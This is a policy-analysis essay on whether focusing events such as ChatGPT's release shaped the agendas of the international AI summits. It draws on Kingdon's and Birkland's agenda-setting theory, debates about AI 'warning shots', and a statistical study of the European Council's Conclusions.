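# How focusing events shaped the agendas of the international AI summits

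## The summits and how their agendas are made

The international AI summits bring together heads of government, ministers, technology executives and researchers to discuss what to do about artificial intelligence. The British government convened the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have hosted since, and Switzerland will host the fifth in June 2027. The texts that governments adopt at the summits are not legally binding, but the series has had practical results. Britain launched the world's first AI safety institute, a government body that tests AI models, around the time of the Bletchley summit, and sixteen AI developers made written safety commitments at the Seoul summit.

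Several other meetings with similar names are not part of the series that began at Bletchley. In about six weeks in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings's *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), G7 leaders met AI executives at Évian in France, all 193 members of the United Nations met in Geneva for a first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN agency held its AI for Good summit, and China prepared to host a World Artificial Intelligence Conference.

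| Place | Dates | Title | Host | Signatories of the declaration | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | United Kingdom | 28 countries and the EU | Bletchley Declaration; an international scientific report on AI safety |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | South Korea, with the UK | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 and the EU | Safety commitments by 16 companies |
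| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit | France, with India | 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI; investment pledges |
| New Delhi | 16–21 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | India | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | New Delhi Declaration; investment pledges |
| Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Geneva AI Summit | Switzerland | – | – |

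Published counts of signatories differ, mostly because governments keep signing after a summit ends. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year after the summit, according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Early press reports from Paris gave 58 countries, and Climate Action later gave 61 in *Leaders from government, business and international organisations*. For New Delhi, IANS, in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), reported 88 endorsements on 21 February and three more within days. The current list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 names. Seoul has two figures because leaders and ministers signed separate documents, both of which appear in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*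 (2024).

The signatories also change from summit to summit. China signed at Bletchley, signed neither Seoul text, and signed again in Paris and New Delhi. The United States and Britain signed every time except in Paris. Russia and Iran, which had signed none of the earlier texts, both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration.

### What the host decides

No treaty created the summit series. The Global Network Initiative complained in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that the series has no governing framework, no central secretariat and no transparent way of choosing hosts. After the New Delhi summit, the Oxford Martin School found in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that governance was informal, hosts drove the agendas and the secretariat was improvised. Switzerland was confirmed as the 2027 host only during the New Delhi summit, sixteen months before the Geneva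 summit. The United Arab Emirates has announced that it will co-host in 2027 and host in 2028, but the Global Network Initiative treated both as unconfirmed. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, spoke in New Delhi of working with the Emirates as the 2028 host, as Digital Watch reported in *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

In practice, the host chooses the title and themes, sets up the working groups and draws up the guest list. Companies and researchers attend by invitation, and hosts have differed widely on how many to invite. In its *AI Safety Summit introduction*, the UK government said it would bring together a small number of countries, academics, companies and civil society representatives. The Paris summit drew more than a thousand participants from over a hundred countries. In New Delhi, Indian officials expected 250,000 people at the conference and its accompanying trade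 exhibition, though Chatham House noted in *Do AI summits work?* (2026) that heads of state and chief executives would hold their own events behind closed doors.

### Agenda, outcome and event

A summit's *agenda* is the set of problems it gives serious attention to. For these meetings, that means the stated scope, the programme and the subjects of the working groups. The *outcomes* are what the summit produces: declarations, company commitments, new institutions, reports and investment announcements. The American and British refusals to sign in Paris changed that summit's outcome but not its agenda, because the programme was almost over. Outcomes can also fall short later, when commitments go unmet. The sixteen companies at Seoul promised to publish safety frameworks before Paris, but the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reported in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that,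 according to a civil society tracker, only six had fully met their commitments by the deadline.

A *focusing event* is a sudden occurrence that pushes a problem onto an agenda. For example, a town council might start debating a pedestrian crossing within a month of a car hitting a child at a junction that residents have complained about for years. In AI, the candidates are mostly product releases, incidents and episodes that go viral.

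How a focusing event can affect a summit depends on when the event happens, because hosts and officials make their decisions in stages. They decide to hold the summit, choose its scope, build a programme and negotiate a text. Governments and companies then make their announcements at the summit itself.

**The decision to hold a summit.** Only the first summit required a decision to start holding them. Rishi Sunak's government announced it on 7 June 2023, just under five months ahead. After that, each summit led to the next. Computer Weekly reported that Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, named South Korea and France as the next two hosts in her opening remarks at Bletchley. The Swiss government declared its interest in hosting two full years ahead, in the Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). An event from 2024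 or later may have changed what a summit was about, but it is a poor explanation of why the summit took place.

**Scope.** The host has the most freedom in setting the scope. The UK government published five objectives about two months before Bletchley and limited the discussion mainly to *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The French title was in use much earlier relative to its summit. Leaders at Seoul referred to an "AI Action Summit" in May 2024, almost nine months before Paris. The Swiss Federal Council set Geneva's theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and two priorities ten months ahead in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The priorities, prosperity for all and trustworthy and safe use, are broad enough to cover almost anything. This breadth is partly deliberate. BAKOM, the Swiss communications office,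 explained in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) that the framework should stay open to new developments in a fast-moving field.

**Programme.** Building a programme is slow and involves many more people. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* reports that France ran five working groups with more than 700 participants and consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the governance group's co-chairs Singh and Verdier, records that the group met for seven months and included 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations. India organised its summit around seven working groups. The British preparations were shorter, but the UK government's *AI Safety Summit summary of pre-summit engagement* describes talks with frontier AI companies, the OECD, the Council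 of Europe and the G7, among others.

Switzerland began preparing earlier than any other host. On 1 April 2026, almost fifteen months before the Geneva summit, two Swiss ambassadors and the founder of the ICT4Peace foundation moderated an invitation-only roundtable in Zürich. An online call for ideas had drawn 55 submissions by the time of ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026). Consultation on this scale gives people with long-standing causes many chances to get them onto the agenda. When an event occurs only a few weeks before the opening, hundreds of people have already worked on the programme. The host can still easily add a session or rewrite a speech, but replacing a workstream would discard months of other people's work.

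The European Union's paperwork is a good guide to the last weeks of bargaining, because the member states must agree before the European Commission can endorse a declaration on the Union's behalf. For the Paris summit, the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that officials opened a written vote on 5 February 2025, extended it twice, and closed it at 7.09 pm on 6 February with every delegation in favour. On 7 February the Council circulated the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) with a small change to its title, and the summit opened on 10 February. Italy voted yes but reserved the right to decide later whether to join the "Public Interest AI Platform" that the statement would launch, saying it did not have enough details.

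The paper trail for New Delhi is longer. By 15 January 2026 the Commission had set out its plan to enter discussions, in the Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026). On 10 February delegations received a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), with the number of signatories still blank, and on 13 February the Council of the EU put the same text forward for endorsement. Leaders met on 19 February. The declaration that India's Ministry of External Affairs published differs from the 10 February draft only in spelling and grammar corrections and the list of endorsers, so nothing that happened in the nine days before the leaders met changed the substance of the text.

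The wording of a summit declaration is settled before the list of signatories, so a late event or change in political mood has more influence over who endorses the text than over what it says. On the second day in Paris, a spokesperson for the British prime minister was still telling journalists that discussions were continuing, Reuters reported, and Britain did not sign. In New Delhi, most people expected the declaration on the Friday, but it appeared late on the Saturday with the endorsement of both the United States and China, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Whatever caused the delay, negotiators did not resolve it by redrafting.

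Governments and companies can make **announcements on the day** without anyone else's consent, so these are the most exposed to recent news. In Paris, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen launched a €200 billion investment initiative, and Emmanuel Macron announced nearly €110 billion in private pledges for France. In New Delhi, AI companies adopted a set of Frontier AI Impact Commitments (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, 2026), and Fortune judged the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Sums like these take time to assemble, so a pledge made two weeks after an event is not necessarily a response to it, although its timing and framing are easier to change than the amount.

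### Risks that produce no event

At Bletchley, governments worried chiefly that people might deliberately misuse frontier AI, for instance to attack computer networks or make biological weapons, or that developers might lose control of it. Either could lead to a disaster on an identifiable date, after which investigators would have a culprit or a faulty system to examine.

*Structural risk* is harm that arises gradually from how AI changes incentives, institutions or the distribution of power and income, with no single accident or culprit. Suppose thousands of firms each let AI do the work they used to give to trainees. No firm does anything unusual, and every system works as intended. Over fifteen years, without any single newsworthy event, the profession becomes short of experienced people, and most of the income it used to pay out shifts to the few companies that own the models.

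The summits have given structural risks some attention. The Bletchley signatories mentioned bias, privacy and the digital divide alongside frontier AI, and the Paris signatories listed market concentration and the future of work among their priorities. The Paris signatories also backed a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs, a sensible way to track a harm that people can see only in statistics. But if events decide what summits take seriously, structural risks start at a disadvantage because they rarely produce such events.

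### The question and the evidence

Product releases, incidents and viral episodes compete with two other explanations for what each summit discussed and agreed: the host's own plans and great-power politics. Chatham House described the New Delhi summit as a monument to India's AI ambitions, a chance to drum up business and to present the country as an alternative partner to the United States and China. India would have wanted those things even without a focusing event that year. Great-power politics matters because the leading AI companies are American and Chinese, so a global agreement that either government rejects is worth little.

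Four summits are too few for statistics on the series itself to show whether focusing events shaped the agendas. Even if all four had taken up the theme of a prominent event from the preceding months, the pattern could be coincidence. If each match had a 50 per cent chance of arising by coincidence, all four would match about 6 per cent of the time, which misses the 5 per cent threshold that researchers commonly use. The real chance is far higher, because AI generates so much news that anyone who looks for a suitable event will nearly always find one. If the chance is 90 per cent, coincidence would produce four matches about two times in three. The host also changed every time, so no calculation can separate the effect of a new host from the effect of whatever else happened that year.

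The usable evidence comes from other sources. Political scientists have worked out what an event must do to change an agenda, though mostly by studying national politics. Older series of leaders' summits have run long enough for researchers to count what leaders discussed and compare it with recent world events. Press releases, drafts and memoirs can show whether the host had planned an item before the event that supposedly prompted it. The AI summ’s declarations can be compared to see what changed from one host to the next, and research on public and political attention bears on whether more attention to one issue means less for another.

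## Theory: what an event must be and do to change an agenda

### Kingdon's three streams

The American political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He wanted to know why some problems suddenly receive serious attention in Washington while others wait for years. Kingdon worked inductively, from interviews with people in health and transport policy, according to *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019).

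Political scientists now call Kingdon's account the *multiple streams framework*. It divides policymaking into three mostly independent streams. In the problem stream, people notice that something is wrong. In the policy stream, officials, researchers and lobbyists develop proposals, often long before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of the public mood, pressure from organised interests and who holds office. A *policy window* is the short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics can come together. Someone has to join them, and Kingdon called the people who do this *policy entrepreneurs*.

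For a summit, the politics stream includes the host's ambitions and the relations between great powers. An event can affect the agenda only if it happens when the politics are favourable and someone has a proposal to offer. Even then, a summit that takes up the theme of a recent event may owe most of its content to the host.

Problems often reach the agenda through *indicators*, measures such as the unemployment rate that show a problem growing. But officials can easily put off dealing with a bad number until next year, and Kingdon thought that many problems "need a little push". He counted three kinds of push as focusing events. The most obvious is a crisis or disaster. The second is a symbol that catches on, as when the CAT scanner, an expensive new imaging machine, came to represent the rising cost of medicine. The third is a policymaker's personal experience of the problem, such as a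 transport minister losing a relative in a crash. Kingdon thought that symbols reinforced something already under way rather than setting agendas by themselves, because people had sensed the problem before they had an image for it.

### Birkland's narrower definition

Thomas Birkland, a political scientist at North Carolina State University, has spent much of his career trying to make Kingdon's idea measurable. He came to think the three-part definition was too broad, because nobody can say exactly when or where a symbol caught on, and advocates promote new symbols constantly. In *After Disaster* (1997), his study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, Birkland kept only the crises and disasters and set four criteria.

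The event must be sudden and relatively rare. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) points out that a plane crash gives no warning and a hurricane gives a few days, so people who want to keep the problem off the agenda have little time to prepare. Rarity matters because people get used to events, and Birkland suspects that events lose their power to focus attention once they become frequent.

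An event must also do harm or reveal possible future harm, so a near miss can qualify. The harm must affect or threaten a definable place or community of interest. Car accidents kill more people than plane crashes, but they kill a few at a time across the country, while the deaths in a plane crash happen in one place on one day. Finally, policymakers and the public must learn of the event at virtually the same time. Officials who hear of a problem weeks before everyone else can treat it as a technical matter or play it down.

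Birkland called an event with these features a *potential* focusing event, because nobody can tell in advance how much attention it will attract. Researchers have to assess that afterwards, and he argued that the effects should show within about two years. That period makes the AI summits hard to study, because they have been held only six to twelve months apart. An event shortly before Bletchley could still have been affecting the agendas in Seoul and Paris, by which time many newer events could also explain the same items.

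### From event to agenda, step by step

One of Birkland's main cases is the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that ran aground off Alaska in March 1989 and spilled millions of gallons of crude oil. The spill met all four criteria and caused what the economist Anthony Downs had called "alarmed discovery", a sudden public realisation that a problem exists. Television viewers saw birds and sea mammals covered in oil, in a place most of them thought of as untouched wilderness. Birkland doubts that the same spill would have had the same effect twenty years earlier, when broadcasters could not have sent the pictures out as quickly, or in an industrial area that had already suffered many spills.

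After a focusing event, advocates blame policy failure, arguing that the event would not have happened, or would have done less damage, if the government had adopted the policy they favour. The *Exxon Valdez* spill might have resulted from lax regulation of tankers, one crew's inattention that night, or the country's demand for petroleum. Each explanation suggests a different remedy, so people who argue over what caused an event are usually also arguing over what to do about it.

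The two sides then fought over how many people the argument should involve. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider had observed that the losing side in a dispute gains by drawing in more people, while the winning side gains by keeping them out. Birkland found this pattern in the congressional record. After the spill, environmental groups testified more often and named particular spills. Oil industry representatives testified less often, and when they did, they talked about oil spills in general.

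Before the *Exxon Valdez* wreck, Congress already had proposals for dealing with oil spills, but legislators had been deadlocked for years. The accident added urgency, and DeLeo and colleagues credit it with breaking the deadlock. The Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990, seventeen months after the wreck, and substantially changed how the United States prevents and responds to spills.

Seventeen months is about as long as most windows stay open. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) lists the five stages of Downs's cycle of public attention: a period before the public notices the problem, alarmed discovery and enthusiasm, a realisation of what significant progress would cost, a gradual decline of interest, and a final stage in which the issue has dropped out of view. Opponents of change can therefore win by waiting. After school shootings in the United States, for example,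 the National Rifle Association and its allies argue that it is wrong to exploit a tragedy and unwise to legislate in haste. But government activity does not simply decline along with public interest. The 1985 study found that it peaked during or immediately after the period of greatest public concern, and a new law or agency can outlast the alarm that produced it.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, two American political scientists, explain why the response to an event is so often out of proportion to it. Governments receive far more information than they can act on, so they ignore most signs of trouble and leave existing policy alone. This under-reaction can last for decades. When the problem finally gets attention, most of it is negative, the small group of officials and firms that ran the policy loses control of it, and the government over-reacts. A minor event can set off a major change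 if enough pressure has built up beforehand. A dramatic summit announcement is therefore weak evidence of how important the preceding event was.

### Why events stay ambiguous

In his 2019 paper, Birkland called his original view of focusing events mechanistic and at best incomplete. He had assumed that investigators would learn what had gone wrong, the range of plausible explanations would narrow, and policymakers would fix the fault. But an event can draw attention without providing new information, and in a field that suffers frequent disasters, one more may teach the experts very little. Large events instead become symbols, which people fill with whatever meaning suits their goals. Birkland also took up Kingdon's point that focusing events need "accompaniments", meaning existing ideas and concerns. An event can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but it does not create new politics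 by itself.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 are his most striking case. The hijackers carried small weapons through airport checkpoints and forced their way into unlocked cockpits. Congress dealt with passenger screening and cockpit doors, but the attacks also revived a much wider range of proposals, from better bomb detectors to stricter checks on airport employees. Most of these had been familiar to aviation experts for years. Measures outside aviation were even less closely connected to how the attacks were carried out. Conservatives had wanted many provisions of the USA Patriot Act, which made terrorism easier to prosecute, well before the attacks. The commission that investigated the attacks published its findings in 2004, long after Congress had passed the Act and created the Department of Homeland Security.

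After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, nuclear companies were far readier than oil companies to discuss their accident before Congress. By all accounts the accident killed nobody, and it did no visible damage. The companies presented it as a success because backup safety systems had prevented something worse. Baumgartner and Jones found that the old pro-nuclear arrangement in Washington had collapsed by 1974, five years before the accident. Nuclear power's decline was already well advanced by 1979, but many people believe that Three Mile Island ended the construction of nuclear plants in America. They remember the accident because it has a date and a name.

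The powers of the responding institution also limit what an event can change. After two students killed thirteen people at Columbine High School in 1999, commentators blamed guns, video games, lax parenting and much else. Congress responded with tougher criminal penalties and money for school security, which were among the few measures it could realistically pass. AI summits have fewer options than Congress, so even a shocking event is likely to lead to a declaration, a voluntary commitment or a new research body, whether or not these address its cause.

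### ChatGPT against the definition

Writers on AI policy often treat the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as the event that put AI on political agendas. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing in the Policy Process?*, call the launch and the rapid spread of generative AI a focusing event. They use Kingdon's framework, in which events qualify easily. Birkland's four criteria are much harder to meet, and DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, concluded that even Covid-19 fully met only one.

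| Criterion | *Exxon Valdez* | Covid-19 (DeLeo and colleagues) | ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden and relatively rare | Yes | Rare, but not sudden | Yes, at the time |
| Harmful, or reveals possible harm | Yes | Yes | No harm at launch; future harm disputed |
| Harm concentrated in a place or community | Yes | No | No |
| Known to policymakers and public together | Yes | No, officials knew first | Yes, roughly |

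ChatGPT fits the criteria of suddenness and publicity well. It "gained immediate popularity and attracted extensive media attention" (Yadlin and Marciano, 2024, *Hallucinating a political future*), and ministers could try it on the same day as anyone else. It was rare at the time, but AI companies now release prominent models every few weeks, and a release that would have astonished people in 2022 gets little notice.

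Harm is the main difficulty in treating the launch of ChatGPT as a focusing event. The launch injured nobody, and according to GZERO Media's *You say you want AI revolution?*, people first reacted with something like "bemused delight at seeing a new trinket". Arguably, the chatbot revealed the possibility of future harm, which is enough under Birkland's definition. But users had to infer that harm, whereas people could see the harm to the Alaskan coast for themselves. Users variously inferred job losses, cheating in schools, the end of humanity, or no harm at all. The possible harm also did not fall on any definable place or group. Even the event's date is somewhat unclear, because press interest had several peaks over the following year, which Yadlin and Marciano used to select the articles they studied.

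ChatGPT fits Kingdon's other two categories better. It became a popular symbol of a technology that specialists had worried about for years, and it gave many policymakers personal experience of that technology. If so, Kingdon's caution about symbols also applies, and the release may have strengthened existing concerns without creating them.

Covid-19 shows that an event can fail Birkland's test and still be important. The pandemic dominated both Congress and the *New York Times*, with a far larger effect than any other disease outbreak since 1995 in DeLeo and colleagues' model, and Congress passed eleven laws in response within months. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that indicators and focusing events lie on a continuum. When cases build up very quickly, people begin to treat them as a single event rather than a statistic, and that event can open several policy windows if it lasts long enough.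 Generative AI in 2023 looks similar, with new models, users and warnings accumulating within a few months. It is more accurate to call that whole period a focusing episode than to attribute its effects to one day in November.

Khanal and colleagues also argue that, whereas an event in Birkland's cases usually puts the responsible industry on the defensive, generative AI concentrated more power in the largest technology companies, which own the technology and have influence in all three of Kingdon's streams. In *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (2026), they add that these companies help to define the problem and promote the solution across many areas of policy at once. The nearest parallel among the older cases is the nuclear industry, which went to Congress after Three Mile Island to offer its own interpretation of the accident. An event can thus put AI on a summit's agenda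 and also give the companies that build it strong influence over what governments do next.

In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) finds a different effect in Britain: the government changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis. Testing this claim requires documents from before the Bletchley summit.

### Events that somebody planned

Birkland's definition of a focusing event excludes events that the main participants in a policy debate can plan for strategic advantage, such as a protest rally. It therefore excludes open letters, including those of 2023, because their organisers choose the wording, the signatories and the date, and publish them to change an agenda. A letter can still be influential later in the process, when policy entrepreneurs use it to interpret an event and attach a proposal to it.

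Product releases are harder to classify because companies plan them all. OpenAI chose ChatGPT's launch date, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the launch with an unremarkable tweet, and GZERO Media reported that several of the biggest technology firms underestimated what would follow. There is little sign that OpenAI was trying to bring about a government summit. However, *(Un)stable diffusions* (McKelvey, Redden and colleagues, 2024) describes generative AI as a development in publicity as much as in technology, and a launch is nearly always a bid for attention.

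Whether a planned act counts as a potential focusing event should depend on whether its planners were seeking the agenda change that followed. If a company times a release to impress delegates who are about to discuss AI investment, and the delegates then discuss its product, the company has lobbied successfully. If a release alarms governments in a way its maker neither wanted nor expected, it can count as a potential focusing event even though someone picked the date. Motives are often hard to establish, so it may remain uncertain whether a release shortly before a summit qualifies.

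### Waiting for warning shots

People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI use the term "warning shot" for a serious but survivable incident that persuades governments to act before a much worse one. Some regard such an incident as close to indispensable. "Without a warning shot, humans tend not to act", according to *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*. Its author gives the example of ignoring advice about an unhealthy diet until a routine blood test showed alarming numbers. A blood test, however, is an indicator in Kingdon's sense, so the example suggests that a clear measurement can sometimes prompt action without a shock.

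Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks that hoping for warning shots is callous and mistaken. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest, and those still listening disagree about what it means. Elmore thinks an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would imply, can recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. After years of thinking about language and computers, Elmore reacted to ChatGPT by leaving a job in another field and starting to campaign, which most people who saw the chatbot did not do.

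*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) turns this scepticism into eight conditions. The event must be sudden, unexpected and vivid, which resembles Birkland's criteria. It must also be likely to happen, and to happen early enough to leave time for a response. People must attribute it to AI, it must turn them against further AI development, and a well-formed policy must be available, with advocates in a position to promote it.

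Most of the imagined disasters fail as focusing events because they would be hard to attribute to AI or would not provoke a backlash against it. Scientists still disagree about the origin of Covid-19, so proving that AI had helped someone create a new virus could be very difficult, and governments might well respond by using more AI to develop vaccines. A cyberattack on a power grid could also lead to more spending on AI for defence. Nor do the most technically severe attacks always get the most attention. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, never reached the pipeline's control systems, but it caused petrol queues and drew in the White House. Attacks that cut off electricity in Ukraine for a few hours got little attention outside the security profession.

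Birkland's cases mostly support the sceptics, since the Oil Pollution Act and the Patriot Act both drew on earlier work. But preparation was not enough by itself, because advocates of oil-spill legislation had been prepared for years and made no progress until a ship hit a reef. The practical disagreement is fairly small, since Elmore accepted a reader's suggestion that campaigners should keep proposals in reserve and build relationships for when policymakers are unusually attentive. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a reason why preparation must also include technical understanding. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could work out what had gone wrong and correct it, but developers often cannot do the same when an AI system behaves unexpectedly.

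A window can also open too early. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) argues that this happened in 2022, when ChatGPT made politicians receptive before most of the dangerous capabilities existed. Safety advocates then had to ask for rules on hypothetical systems. Such rules are unpopular because they impose immediate burdens for distant benefits, and people whose warnings do not soon come true lose credibility. Leicht notes that advocates used the example of AI-designed pathogens to make the danger vivid. This gave some decision-makers a more urgent sense of the risk than the evidence then justified, and the advocates lost credibility when later studies found that current systems posed a limited threat.

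Leicht would have used the first window mainly to build institutions such as the AI safety institutes, which met little opposition and could make credible recommendations when the next window opened. Patience makes sense if AI becomes dangerous gradually, because medium-sized harms will open more windows. If the change is abrupt, the first window may be the only one, and Leicht acknowledges that the case for restraint is then less persuasive.

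### Four tests for a claimed effect

The theory suggests four checks on any claim that an event shaped a summit's agenda.

**The event must have come before the agenda item was fixed.** The popular account of Three Mile Island fails this test because it blames the accident for the decline of nuclear power, which began years earlier. For a summit, the event must have come before the host settled the scope or the working groups, not just before the opening day.

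**Participants or documents cite the event.** Birkland describes how advocates cite an event to argue that policy has failed, as the environmental groups did after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. If nobody who prepared a summit mentions the event in a speech, draft or memoir, it is unlikely to have mattered much. But politicians also cite recent events to justify decisions they have already made, and people who want to contain an issue avoid naming the event, as the oil companies did. A private document written before the decision is therefore stronger evidence than a speech given afterwards.

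**The agenda item matches the event's content.** An incident in which an AI system helped hackers break into a hospital should lead to discussion of cybersecurity. If the summit responds with a fund for AI start-ups, the idea probably came from somewhere else. The Patriot Act shows that an event can still have an effect when the two don't match. The September 11 attacks created an opportunity to pass legislation, and other people decided what to put in it. In such a case, the event helps to explain when governments acted, but not what they chose to do.

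**The host's earlier plans do not already explain the item.** Because events need accompaniments, an older proposal will nearly always exist, and its existence alone should not count against the event. Bills on oil spills existed long before 1989, but Congress was not about to pass them. The item fails this test only if the host had already committed to it, for instance by announcing a theme or setting up a working group. A later event may still bring forward a decision or change its emphasis, but that is a smaller effect than putting the problem on the agenda.

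## Statistical studies of events on leaders' agendas

The four tests examine one event at a time, and people tend to pick events that seem to have influenced an agenda. To find out how often events reach a leaders' agenda, a researcher needs a list of all the events that might have done so, including the forgotten ones. The closest study of this kind covers the European Council, the meeting of the heads of state or government of the European Union's member countries. The leaders have met since 1975, two or three times a year at first and four to seven times a year since the mid-1990s. They publish Conclusions after each regular meeting.

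### Which events reach the European Council

In *Upsetting the agenda*, Alexandrova (2015) assembled a list of 4,725 potential focusing events outside the EU between 1975 and 2012. The list combines three databases and contains 3,615 disasters, 184 terrorist attacks and 926 entries for armed conflicts, each covering one year of one conflict. To be included, a disaster had to have killed at least 1,000 people or affected at least 10,000, and a terrorist attack had to have killed or injured at least 100. Alexandrova then marked every section of the Conclusions that dealt with one of these events or took it as a starting point.

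Only 97 of the 4,725 events, about 2 per cent, reached the agenda. Yet more than half of the summits took up some crisis, and about 9 per cent of all the text in the Conclusions concerned external events. Both findings can be true because there are far more events than summits. Someone who reads only the Conclusions will think that events matter a good deal, because the Conclusions leave out the events that never reached the agenda. Anyone who starts from an AI summit and looks back for the event behind it also misses those events, and is likely to overestimate how often events reach the agenda.

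Some of the leaders' choices look arbitrary. They issued a declaration on the Iranian earthquake of June 1990 but did not mention the Haitian earthquake of January 2010, which killed more than 200,000 people. Their next meeting after that earthquake dealt only with the Greek debt crisis. They condemned the hostage-taking at a Moscow theatre in 2002 but did not mention the siege of a school in Beslan two years later in their Conclusions, although the two attacks killed and injured similar numbers of hostages.

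Alexandrova used a logistic regression, a model that estimates how each feature of an event changes the odds that leaders will discuss it. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 20 per cent chance means odds of one to four. Each additional unit of a feature with coefficient *b* multiplies the odds by *e* to the power *b*, where *e* is about 2.718. The model covers 1988 to 2012 because the trade figures it uses begin in 1988.

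| Feature of the event | Coefficient | Odds of reaching the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster rather than violent act | −2.268 | multiplied by 0.10 |
| Violent act in a neighbouring country | 1.994 | multiplied by 7.3 |
| 1,000 more deaths in a disaster | 0.00848 | multiplied by 1.009 |
| 1,000 more deaths in a violent act | 0.0415 | multiplied by 1.04 |
| 10 more potential events worldwide that year | −0.0117 per event | multiplied by 0.89 |
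| 10 more potential events in the same country | −0.00761 per event | multiplied by 0.93 |

The article's text misstates two of these effects. It gives the odds as 0.10 per cent higher for man-made incidents than for natural disasters, and 6.35 per cent higher for man-made events in neighbouring countries than for those elsewhere. The article does not state which type of event has the value 1 in the model, but leaders discussed 0.5 per cent of the disasters and 7.2 per cent of the violent acts, so the negative coefficient must belong to disasters. The odds of reaching the agenda were therefore about a tenth as high for a disaster as for an otherwise similar violent act. For man-made events in neighbouring countries, the odds were about 7.3 times as high as for those elsewhere, an increase of 635 per cent. A war with a 5 per cent chance of reaching the agenda if it broke out far away would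 have about a 28 per cent chance if it broke out next to the EU.

The effects are thus much larger than the article's wording suggests, but the estimates are rough. For neighbouring countries, the standard error is compatible with odds anywhere from just under four times to nearly fifteen times as high. The difference between disasters and violent acts is also less certain than one coefficient implies. When Alexandrova let the effect of deaths vary between the two types, the difference was statistically significant only for events that killed roughly 150,000 to 510,000 people, and very few events are that deadly.

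Alexandrova expected man-made events to reach the agenda more often because leaders can blame someone for them and try to prevent the next one. In the study, "man-made" covers wars and terrorist attacks, while industrial accidents count as disasters. A terrorist attack with a weapon made using AI would count as man-made, but the failure of an AI system would probably count as a disaster if nobody intended harm. The Chernobyl nuclear explosion of 1986 was the only disaster in a neighbouring country that the European Council discussed, but the model omits it because it happened before the trade figures begin.

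Events were less likely to reach leaders' agendas in years with more potential events, the number of which varied from 49 to 237 a year. This result appears when the model includes all types of event together, but the yearly total made no clear difference in separate models for disasters and violent acts. The effect of repeated events in one country is more consistent, and Alexandrova describes it as a kind of disaster fatigue. It supports Birkland's suspicion that frequent events lose their power to focus attention, although countries that suffer many disasters may also differ from others in ways the model does not measure.

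A second model covers only the events that leaders discussed and estimates the share of the Conclusions each one received. Neither the type of event nor the number of deaths had a clear effect. An event in a neighbouring country received about 3 percentage points more of the Conclusions than one elsewhere, a large difference when the average was 3.4 per cent. The prose again gives a much smaller figure, 0.05 points. Events in countries that traded heavily with the EU also received somewhat more. Alexandrova concludes that humanitarian concern and self-interest both influence which events leaders take up, but that self-interest alone determines how much attention they get.

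These models measure published text, which is closer to a summit's declaration than to its programme. An event counts as reaching the agenda even if it gets only a paragraph of condolences, and a section that begins with an event counts in full even if it moves on to other business. According to the European Council's *The European Council conclusions in figures*, officials typically attached responses to world events as annexes until the EU gained a diplomatic service after 2009. An annex can leave the planned agenda unchanged. However, six informal or extraordinary summits each dealt only with matters arising from a single event, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the start of the war between Russia and Georgia in 2008.

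### Other reasons why attention shifts

The study of external events starts from the event, but other researchers have started from sudden changes in attention and looked for their causes. Alexandrova cites van Assche's 2012 study of the Belgian government's agenda, which linked about 40 per cent of the large shifts in attention to focusing events. Elections and changes of leader did not seem to matter. That is a large share for focusing events, which are rare, but most of the large shifts had some other origin.

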